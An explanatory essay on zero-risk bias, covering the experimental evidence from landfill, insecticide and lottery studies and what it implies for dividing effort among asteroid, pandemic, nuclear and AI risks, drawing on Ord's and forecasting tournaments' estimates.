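# Zero-risk bias in setting priorities among catastrophic and existential risks

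## What zero-risk bias is and how well it is established

Zero-risk bias is the tendency to prefer eliminating one risk completely over an equally costly option that would reduce total risk more. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with everyday hazards such as polluted groundwater and household chemicals. It may also matter when governments, charities and researchers divide their effort among dangers to all of humanity, such as asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence.

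A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms people on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people and then ended would be catastrophic but not existential, while an asteroid impact that left no survivors would be both.

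Choosing to eliminate a risk completely shows zero-risk bias only if another option, at the same cost, would have reduced total risk more. Sometimes eliminating one risk also saves the most lives, and then choosing to do so is reasonable. Some published figures on the bias are based on choices that do not meet this condition.

### The clean-up problem

The standard demonstration comes from a survey about toxic waste. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, described two cities whose landfills leak into the groundwater. The larger city has 2 million people, and its landfill will cause 8 cases of cancer a year. The smaller has 1 million people and will see 4 cases. Funds are limited, and respondents had to rank three plans. Half of them saw these numbers:

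| Plan | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both landfills | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Clean the smaller city's landfill completely | 7 | 0 | 5 |

The complete clean-up leaves seven cancer cases a year and the other plans leave six, so anyone who wants the fewest cancers should rank it last. Of those who saw this version, 42% did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first. Fairness between the cities does not justify these rankings, because the risk per person starts out the same in both, at four cases per million, and the first plan halves it for everyone.

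The other half of the respondents saw a version in which the complete clean-up also brought the larger city down to 6 cases, so all three plans prevented 6. In this version, 18% ranked the complete clean-up first. Baron and colleagues counted this as zero-risk bias too, but it fails the test because nobody who chose that plan gave up any reduction in risk. The 18% is also not a sign of much attraction to zero, because people ranking three plans at random, without ties, would put each one first a third of the time.

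Some of the 42% may also reflect careless answers, since someone who ranked the plans at random would have had a two-in-three chance of failing to put the worst one last. The differences between groups look more systematic. Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. This pattern is consistent with training correcting the bias, but it could also arise if some people did the arithmetic and others didn't.

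Baron and colleagues mailed 2,357 questionnaires to chief executives of oil and chemical companies, economists, environmentalists, experts on hazardous waste policy, retired and semi-retired judges, and legislators (or their staff). They got 433 back, about 18%, with return rates ranging from 8.9% among the legislators to 44.5% among the judges. They did not treat the samples as representative. They also warned that they could not tell from a mailed questionnaire why people answer as they do, and that conclusions about bias "must remain tentative" without more careful laboratory work.

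### The certainty effect

An earlier study measured how much people would pay to eliminate a risk. For *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) surveyed 1,519 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper examined either a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet bowl cleaner, both fictitious products with professionally printed labels. The interviewer explained that the product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles, and asked how much more the shopper would pay for safer versions.

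Shoppers without young children would pay $1.04 extra, on average, for an insecticide that cut both risks from 15 to 10. They would pay another 34 cents to go from 10 to 5. Standard economic theory predicts this decline, since people who have already bought some safety have less money left and face less risk. But the last step, from 5 to 0, was worth $2.41 to them, about seven times as much as the step before it. Depending on the product and the injuries, 59% to 75% of respondents valued the last step more than the previous one.

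The usual psychological explanation for this jump is the certainty effect, which is people's tendency to give more weight to a change that makes an outcome certain than to an equal change between two uncertain levels. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with gambles. When they offered participants a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, 78% chose the $30. They then divided both probabilities by four, which kept the ratio between them the same but made the $30 uncertain. Offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30 option.

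Their prospect theory, a general account of how people choose under risk, explains the effect through decision weights. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are, but give impossible events no weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a 5% risk carries the weight of 13% and a 10% risk the weight of 19%. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% then feels like a gain of 6 points, and cutting it from 5% to zero feels like a gain of 13, though both cuts remove 5 percentage points of risk.

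Paying extra for the last step is not in itself zero-risk bias, because it doesn't sacrifice a larger reduction. Another comparison of the shoppers' answers comes closer. They would pay $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisonings while skin poisonings stayed at 15 per 10,000 bottles, and $1.85 for the reverse. Either change prevents 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles. They would pay only $1.37 for an insecticide that cut both risks by 10 and so prevented 20 injuries. In seven of eight such comparisons, across both products and households with and without small children, shoppers would pay more to eliminate one risk than for the larger total reduction, although some of the differences were only cents. The payments were hypothetical, and Viscusi and colleagues did not design the study to measure how large such premiums are in the population.

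Viscusi and colleagues concluded that the premium for eliminating a risk probably came from how people treat each particular risk, for instance by overestimating low probabilities. Peace of mind would also be a sensible reason to pay more, but it doesn't appear to be the main one. If it were, shoppers should have paid a special premium for eliminating both insecticide risks together, since only then could they stop worrying about the product. Instead, they valued eliminating both at $3.78, slightly less than the sum of their values for eliminating each one separately. People seem to value eliminating one hazard even when another remains.

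### A trait or a response to the task

The share of people who show the bias depends heavily on who measures it and how. Before 2017, published rates ranged from the 11% who ranked complete clean-up first to a supposed 89% of the Greensboro shoppers, a figure that is correct only if it includes people who valued the last two steps equally. Elisabeth Schneider, Bernhard Streicher and colleagues tried to explain this range in *Measuring the Zero-Risk Bias*, a paper in Leplow's *Applied Psychological Measurement* (2017), an issue of a German psychology journal. They wanted to know whether the bias was an artefact of how it was measured.

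Their first study gave 121 Bavarian students two pots of 40 balls each. One pot held 12 losing balls (8 for half the students) and the other held 2. Each student had to draw one ball from each pot, and would lose a piece of candy if either ball was a losing one or gain a second piece if neither was. Before drawing, students could either remove both losing balls from the safer pot, which left a 30% (or 20%) chance of losing, or remove losing balls from the riskier pot until it also held only 2, which left a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Only 14% of students chose to clear the safer pot.

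The same students then read a story with almost the same structure, in which their employer was restructuring and they faced a 30% (or 20%) chance of a transfer to one distant site and a 5% chance of a transfer to another. They could cut the larger risk to 5% or the smaller one to zero. This time 47% chose zero. Whether the larger risk was 30% or 20% made no detectable difference to students' choices in either task.

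In the second study, 40 other students read about the lottery on paper instead of playing it, and 37.5% chose to clear the safer pot. Schneider and colleagues suggested that abstract tasks elicit the bias and concrete ones suppress it. The comparison is between two separate samples, one of which played for real candy, so other explanations are possible, as they acknowledged. The subject of the choice also mattered. Among 115 students and business people in the third study, 40% took the zero option in the transfer story and 33% in a financial one, but only about 11% did when the story concerned health. In the fourth, 50 students imagined giving first aid to two accident victims, one with a 30% risk of dying and the other with a 5% risk. Two students gave all their aid to the second victim to make that person's survival certain.

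One of Schneider and colleagues' figures should be left out of the count, because the people it describes gave up nothing, whatever their reasons. In the third study, the researchers also asked people to distribute 10 losing balls between two pots that each held 50 winners, and 31% put all the losers in one pot. The researchers recorded this as a preference for zero risk, but it also gives the best chance of winning, at 50/60 (83.3%), compared with (50/55)² (82.6%) for an even split.

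With that figure removed, the bias still appeared in every kind of task, at rates between 4% and 47%. But a student's choice in one task did not significantly predict the same student's choice in the next. Erdfelder and Leplow concluded in the issue's opening editorial that the bias "appears to be a state rather than a stable trait".

That may be slightly too strong. In the candy study, 11 of the 17 students who cleared the safer pot also chose the zero option in the transfer story (65%), compared with 46 of the other 104 (44%). A trait would produce a gap in this direction, but chance alone could easily produce it too (p = .117). The second study had only 40 participants, and the third relied on the flawed ball-distribution task. One yes-or-no choice per task is also a crude measure of a trait, and the problem is not limited to this bias. According to the German science news service idw,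 Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, also in 2017, found a general factor of risk-taking in people's judgements of themselves and their accounts of everyday risky behaviour, while other measures did not seem to capture any preference that held across situations.

The data rule out zero-risk bias as a strong, general trait, but it could still be a weak one. That is enough to discourage the common practice of labeling a person, profession or funding body as prone to zero-risk thinking and then discounting whatever they propose. The same people who choose the zero-risk option on paper may avoid it when the balls are in front of them. In a 2019 chapter on perceived safety, Raue and Schneider describe choosing zero as a heuristic that spares people the work of weighing statistics. If so, the bias should appear when the weighing is hard and fade when the better option is easy to see.

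### From landfills to global risks

The participants in these experiments were not choosing between threats to humanity. The best-known survey of how cognitive biases might distort thinking about such threats is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human rationality. It covers overconfidence, scope neglect (the failure to care more as the numbers grow) and many other biases, but does not name zero-risk bias or the certainty effect. The omission proves little, since Yudkowsky warned that he was covering only a small subset. His nearest example is an experiment by Paul Slovic and colleagues on airport safety equipment. Average support for buying the equipment was 10.4 on a 20-point scale when it was described as "saving 150 lives", and 13.6 when it was described as saving 98% of 150 lives. A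 number close to its maximum looks impressive, and the same effect may make cleaning a landfill completely seem more valuable than it is.

Yudkowsky also observed that there was not yet an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths have since run experiments on how people allocate resources among risks, but the claim that zero-risk bias affects real decisions about pandemics or nuclear war is still an inference from smaller cases.

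The smaller cases give mixed evidence about whether zero-risk bias would affect decisions on global risks. Global risks usually reach decision-makers as abstract descriptions on paper, the format in which Schneider's participants chose the zero-risk option most often. But global risks also involve lives, and participants chose that option least often in the health and first-aid stories. The bias is also easier to identify in an experiment, where participants were told every probability, each option cost the same, and the zero-risk option was guaranteed to eliminate the risk. A minister choosing between asteroid defence and vaccine research has none of these conditions, so anyone who accuses the minister of zero-risk bias first has to estimate how much each option would reduce total risk.

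## How eliminating one risk compares with shrinking another

To compare asteroid defence with vaccine research, the minister needs a measure that covers both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one for choices made for the good of humanity as a whole. His rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

### Maxipok and its critics

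Bostrom argues that if humanity could last for millions of years, an existential catastrophe would destroy far more than the lives of the people it killed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he suggested that even a tiny reduction in existential risk might therefore be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. But he offered maxipok, the principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb, because morality has other ends too.

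Under maxipok, eliminating one risk is worth only what it adds to the chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe, with no bonus for reaching zero. Raising that chance from 95% to 100% is worth the same as raising it from 80% to 85%, because both add 5 percentage points. The Greensboro shoppers, by contrast, valued the last cut in risk far more than the one before it.

The main objection to maxipok is that it treats all futures without a catastrophe as equally OK, even though they can differ greatly in value. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi give an example in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable.

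Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without the world government. Its expected value is then 99 without the government (99% of 100) and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, although on these numbers it would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Maxipok would also favour a government that cut the risk from 2% to 1% for the same loss of value, so the attraction of zero doesn't explain the mistake.

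Bostrom anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, the differences among surviving futures would hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a dictator who ruled forever might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up the resources of space, in which case the future could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal, depending on who got what.

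Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe fade over time. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check the copies for changes. They think that some values or institutions becoming effectively permanent in the coming century is at least as likely as extinction.

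The critics' objection succeeds against maxipok as a strict rule, but Bostrom never claimed it was one. The objection matters most when a safety measure would change what kind of society survives. A choice between asteroid defence and vaccine research probably has few such side effects, so maxipok is a reasonable guide there. The critics would also count the quality of the surviving future, but this, like maxipok, gives no reason to value removing the last percentage point of a risk more than removing any other.

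### Surviving several risks at once

To apply maxipok to several risks, one has to combine them. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each:

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Raising one of these survival probabilities from s to s + d multiplies the total by (s + d)/s, or 1 + d/s, so the same improvement d does more good where s is low. This assumes that reducing one risk leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true if, for instance, an attacker turns to a remaining weakness.

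*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes a version of Russian roulette, credited to the economist Richard Zeckhauser, that shows how unintuitive this comparison is. A player must fire a six-chamber revolver at his own head but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Kahneman and Tversky judged that most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Either removal adds one sixth to the chance of survival, but removing one of four bullets multiplies that chance by 1.5 (from 2/6 to 3/6), while removing the only bullet multiplies it by 1.2 (from 5/6 to 1).

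A rational player of Russian roulette should pay more to remove one of four bullets from a six-chamber revolver than to remove the only bullet, as John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *Willingness to Pay* (1996). With three bullets left, he still has a one-half chance of dying, so the money he gives up is worth less to him. Suppose money is worthless to him if he dies and worth its face value if he lives. He should then pay up to a third of his wealth to remove one of four bullets, but only up to a sixth to remove the only one.

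That argument depends on how much money is worth to someone after death, which has little to do with global risks. A closer analogy is a player who must survive one shot from each of two six-chamber revolvers, the first with four bullets and the second with one. The chance of surviving both is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 28%. Emptying the second gun raises it to 33%, but taking one bullet out of the first raises it to 42%, even though three bullets remain in it.

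The difference shrinks when the risks are smaller. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a one-point improvement in the first raises the chance of surviving both by only 10% more than a one-point improvement in the second. For risks of this size, adding up the percentage points each option removes is usually good enough.

### How people divide a budget

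In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested how well people handle this kind of problem. Their 2,072 participants, recruited online in the United States, imagined running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They had $100 million to divide among three independent risks and were told to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. For each risk, they saw the chance of disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it.

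The best way to split money among risks depends on the baseline chance of surviving each risk and on its addressability, meaning how much a given amount of money raises that chance. The optimal rule is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to addressability. Spending raises that ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the money should be split between the two risks so that their ratios rise together.

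Suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 40%, 45% and 80%, and that spending the full $100 million on just one of them would raise its chance by 40, 30 or 10 percentage points. The ratios of survival chance to gain are 1, 1.5 and 8. The first $50 million should go to the first risk, which brings its ratio up to 1.5. The other $50 million should go in equal parts to the first two risks, so that the first gets $75 million in total, the second $25 million and the third nothing. That gives humanity a 29.4% chance of surviving all three, compared with 24.4% if each risk gets a third of the money.

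Participants divided their money more evenly than was optimal. Elga and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, which is zero when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when each of the three risks gets a third. The optimal divisions averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of this gap may come from averaging, because the researchers seem to have calculated entropy from the mean division for each problem. If half the participants put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the mean would be an even split between the two, even though no participant divided their money.

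The participants also paid too little attention to low survival odds. To measure this, the researchers fitted a simple formula that gave separate weights to baseline survival and addressability. In the first experiment, participants' weight on addressability was 2.39, not far below the 2.98 that best matched the optimal divisions. Their weight on baseline survival was 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the optimal divisions.

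Neither of two rewordings of the problems helped. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. A second group also saw how many times larger the chance of avoiding each disaster would become if the whole budget went to that risk. In the second group, 59% failed a test question, compared with about a third of people given the other versions. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce total existential risk.

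These mistakes may do less harm in practice than they did in the experiment. The problems included survival chances as low as 1%, and the baseline matters much less when humanity is likely to survive each risk. Dividing money among risks is also more sensible in the real world, where the first million dollars spent on a neglected risk probably does more than the hundredth. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that under diminishing returns, the best budget makes an extra dollar do the same good for every risk that receives money.

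Participants in Elga's experiment gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Zero-risk bias can lead to the same mistake, because the risk that is easiest to eliminate is often one that humanity would probably survive anyway. Participants did not favor any one risk as strongly as someone with the bias would. The experiment did not test for the bias directly, however, because even the full $100 million was never enough to eliminate a risk.

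### When it makes sense to aim for zero

The calculations so far cover a single period, but over many centuries there is a good argument for bringing total risk close to zero. David Thorstad sets out the mathematics in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a model he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. In the model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has value v. The chance of surviving i centuries in a row is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of all future centuries adds up to v(1 − r)/r.

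At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century. At 10% it is worth 9v, and at 1% it is worth 99v. The same lasting reduction is therefore worth more when total risk is lower. A permanent cut from 10% to 9% adds about 1.1v, while one from 2% to 1% adds 50v. Putting more resources into removing the last few points of risk is reasonable here, because even a low risk that recurs every century eventually ends humanity.

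A cut that lasts only for this century is worth far less. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the cut is worth fr × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk therefore adds v/2, or half the value of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Eliminating it adds v, twice as much as halving it.

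Thorstad uses this result to argue against people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. If risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to enjoy most of the future they hope to save. Even a 10% cut in risk in every future century adds only about 0.56v if the starting risk is 20%. Eliminating all existential risk forever would have infinite value in this model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

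The result changes if today's danger is temporary. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk in each of this century and the next, and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v instead of 0.1v. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth about 0.4v. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon, since new technologies make the present dangerous and will probably keep arriving.

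In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to a related paper by Thorstad, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argued that even a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk makes avoiding a catastrophe today very valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding today's catastrophe. Avoiding the catastrophe would then be worth a hundredth as much, which is still an enormous amount if the future could hold 10^52 people. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on small probabilities of vast futures. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, listed 18 premises that may be needed for one popular account of how risk could fall that low, in which well-designed AI ends the dangerous period. He considered it reasonable to give that account a low probability.

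In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's goal is a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects passages on this goal. Ord considers zero risk "an impossible target" and thinks that attempts to reach it could backfire. He also considers a constant 1% per century too high, because humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thinks lasting institutions and a better understanding of the risks could help bring about such a decline, since they would reduce risk in many centuries at once.

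### Which risk to finish first

This argument supports reducing total risk, but it does not justify eliminating a small risk while a large one remains. Suppose humanity faces two independent risks each century, one of 10% and one of 1%. The table shows the effects of several permanent changes.

| Permanent change | Total risk per century | Value of the expected future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 8.2v |
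| Eliminate the 1% risk | 10% | 9v |
| Halve the 10% risk | 5.95% | 15.8v |
| Eliminate the 10% risk | 1% | 99v |

Eliminating the smaller risk adds about 0.8v, while halving the larger one adds about 7.6v. If the two cost the same, choosing to eliminate the smaller risk is zero-risk bias. The smaller risk becomes a much better target once the larger one is gone, because it then accounts for all the remaining danger.

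The answer can change if one reduction lasts and the other doesn't. Halving the 10% risk for this century only is worth about 0.45v, less than the 0.8v from eliminating the 1% risk forever. Eliminating the smaller risk is then the better choice because the reduction lasts, even though halving the larger risk prevents more risk this century. Permanently cutting the larger risk from 10% to 9% would be slightly better still, at about 0.9v, even though it eliminates neither risk.

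Eradication can also save money. A country that has reduced a contagious disease by 99% usually has to keep vaccinating, because the remaining cases can start new outbreaks. If the disease disappears everywhere, vaccination can stop. The World Health Organization declared smallpox, the best-known example, eradicated in 1980, and countries ended routine vaccination against it.

The savings from no longer having to control a risk can justify an expensive final push to eradicate it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, permanently ending a programme that costs $100 million a year is worth about $3.3 billion today. An eradication campaign can therefore cost less in the long run than a control programme with the same budget this year, and a fair comparison has to count how much the savings could reduce other risks.

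The savings depend on the danger not returning once efforts against it stop. Smallpox was a good candidate for eradication because the virus had no animal host from which it could return. But eradicating it did not bring the risk to zero. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a laboratory that held the virus. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep official stocks, and some governments pay to store vaccine.

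## Asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI compared

Deciding which global risk to work on first requires estimates of the size of each. The most widely quoted estimates come from Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 6. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reprints them in full. The table covers four of the risks included in Ord's total and shows how many percentage points each cut would add to the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Unaligned AI means AI whose goals conflict with humanity's.

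| Risk | Ord's estimate | Gain from eliminating it | Gain from cutting it by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points | 0.00001 points |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 points | 0.33 points |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 points | 1 point |

Eliminating the risk from asteroid impacts would reduce overall risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, while cutting AI risk by a tenth would reduce it by a full point. Cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would reduce overall risk three times as much as eliminating the risk from nuclear war. Someone who accepted these numbers and still chose to eliminate the smaller risk at the same cost would be making the same mistake as the people who ranked the complete landfill clean-up first.

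### Where Ord's numbers come from

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord described the figures as his own order-of-magnitude judgements. He did not think the evidence in the book would compel a reader to accept them. He calculated his AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

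Estimates of natural risks have a firmer basis than estimates of human-made ones. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and at a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million. The natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1%. This argument doesn't work for dangers people created only recently. Ord rated engineered pandemics about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, because natural pathogens evolve to spread, while someone designing a weapon might be trying to kill everyone.

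Ord also assumes in his 1 in 6 estimate that people will respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If humanity mostly kept ignoring them, he would put the risk at about 1 in 3.

Ord returned to the subject in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new numbers. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026. He saw mixed changes in pandemic and AI risk. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, for example, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. AI companies were competing harder, but governments had started to take the danger seriously.

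He added that none of the risks had changed much, given that he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of 10. The rapid progress of AI since then mainly affects the 50% in his AI estimate. Raising it to 90% and keeping the 20% would give a risk of 18%.

### Why asteroids are the nearly solved case

Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and first had evidence in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. In 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks larger than Earth. Congress ordered NASA in 1998 to find the asteroids more than 1 kilometre across, the size at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or about 20%, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA has since counted 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, so it has found about 95%.

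The most dangerous asteroids are at least 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Astronomers know of four that come near Earth and think there are no others. In an average century, the chance of one hitting Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance for the next 100 years is at most a hundredth of that, because none of the four is on course to hit.

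The surveys lowered this estimate by showing that the coming century was already safer than average. A survey prevents a disaster only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course and somebody can then do something about it.

Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten existential catastrophe. In 2022, NASA changed the path of Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid, by crashing its DART spacecraft into it. But Dimorphos is only about 160 metres across, and an asteroid 10 kilometres across would have roughly 250,000 times its mass. Comets are even harder to defend against. In an average century, the largest comets are about as likely to hit Earth as the largest asteroids, but they arrive from the outer solar system at high speed and astronomers struggle to see them coming. Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 estimate includes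 comets, so finishing the asteroid surveys would not eliminate the risk.

Better deflection technology could add to the danger. In *The Precipice*, Ord points out that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. When the natural risk is as low as 1 in 150 million, even a very small chance of deliberate misuse could outweigh it.

Most of the remaining work concerns smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city but not humanity. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had found about 40% of an estimated 25,000. The Washington Times (2026), which reported her remarks, added that humanity currently has no way to deflect the rest. NASA knows of no asteroid this large with a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next 100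 years.

A space telescope called NEO Surveyor should speed up the search. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a funding shortage delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The telescope should reach the 90% target within 10 to 12 years of operation.

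### Does spending show the bias?

Spending on the four risks is hard to compare because the available figures measure different things. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that NASA's annual budget for finding near-Earth objects had grown from $4 million to $40 million by 2014. The cost of NEO Surveyor is additional. For engineered pandemics, the international treaty banning biological weapons had four staff in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, but had stopped by the time of Ord's 2024 talk. Spending on AI safety is the hardest to total because companies do much of the work themselves and don't separate it neatly from product development.

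These figures don't show total spending on each risk, because governments also spend heavily on public health and diplomacy, which reduce pandemic and nuclear risk but aren't labelled as spending on those risks. The steady support for asteroid detection still needs explaining, since Ord considers the risk so small.

Zero-risk bias is not a good explanation for spending on the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the 140-metre asteroids, not all of them, and these are too small to cause extinction. The telescope would be a very poor buy as a way to prevent extinction. Even if it removed the whole 1-in-1,000,000 risk of extinction from an impact, its $1.6 billion cost would work out at $16 trillion per percentage point of risk removed. It makes more sense as protection against smaller disasters, which are far more likely.

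Asteroid work also had practical and political advantages. One country could afford the search, and once astronomers have found an asteroid, predicting whether it will hit Earth takes fairly simple physics. Congress gave NASA clear targets with support from both parties. The impact on Jupiter and two 1998 films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, made the danger easy to imagine.

Ord puts the risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets, yet supervolcanoes get much less attention. Zero-risk bias could explain this, since nobody knows how to eliminate the risk. Tractability could also explain it, since scientists have never watched a supervolcano build up to an eruption and wouldn't know how to interpret the warning signs. A funder's choice between two options of equal cost would be better evidence, but the history of asteroid detection offers no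 clear example.

### What other forecasters think

Ord's figures are one person's judgement, and other people's estimates differ enough to change some of the comparisons. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions.

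The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The tournament counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, a broader category, and cover the period to about 2120.

| Risk | Ord | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
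| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1.01% (includes natural ones) |
| All causes | about 17% | 1% | 6% |

Rose Hadshar's post with the institute on the AI results also gives the superforecasters' estimate for all non-human causes together, 0.0043%. The comparison between asteroids and AI still holds even on the superforecasters' low figure for AI, because eliminating all non-human risks would reduce overall risk by about a ninth as much as cutting AI risk by a tenth.

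By the superforecasters' figures, eliminating nuclear risk would reduce overall risk 74 times as much as cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth. It would also do more than cutting AI risk by a tenth, with a reduction of 0.074 percentage points compared with 0.038. The experts' figures rank the three options in the same order, although only seven people supplied the pandemic estimate. On these numbers, choosing to eliminate nuclear risk would not be zero-risk bias if it cost no more than the alternatives, but in practice it would probably cost far more.

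Nuclear war looks even worse if disasters short of extinction count. The superforecasters gave it a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens. But both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in a survey after the tournament, which asked them to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks.

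Readers have reason to be wary of both groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to bring the groups' views closer.

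In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Nobody has shown how large this effect is among experts or superforecasters.

In the first accuracy check, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and accuracy on these questions had almost no relationship with beliefs about long-run risk, so the check did not settle who was right.

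Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The superforecasters' headline figure for AI is therefore probably too low by their own reasoning, since those who answered a follow-up survey raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1% when assuming that human-level AI would arrive by 2070.

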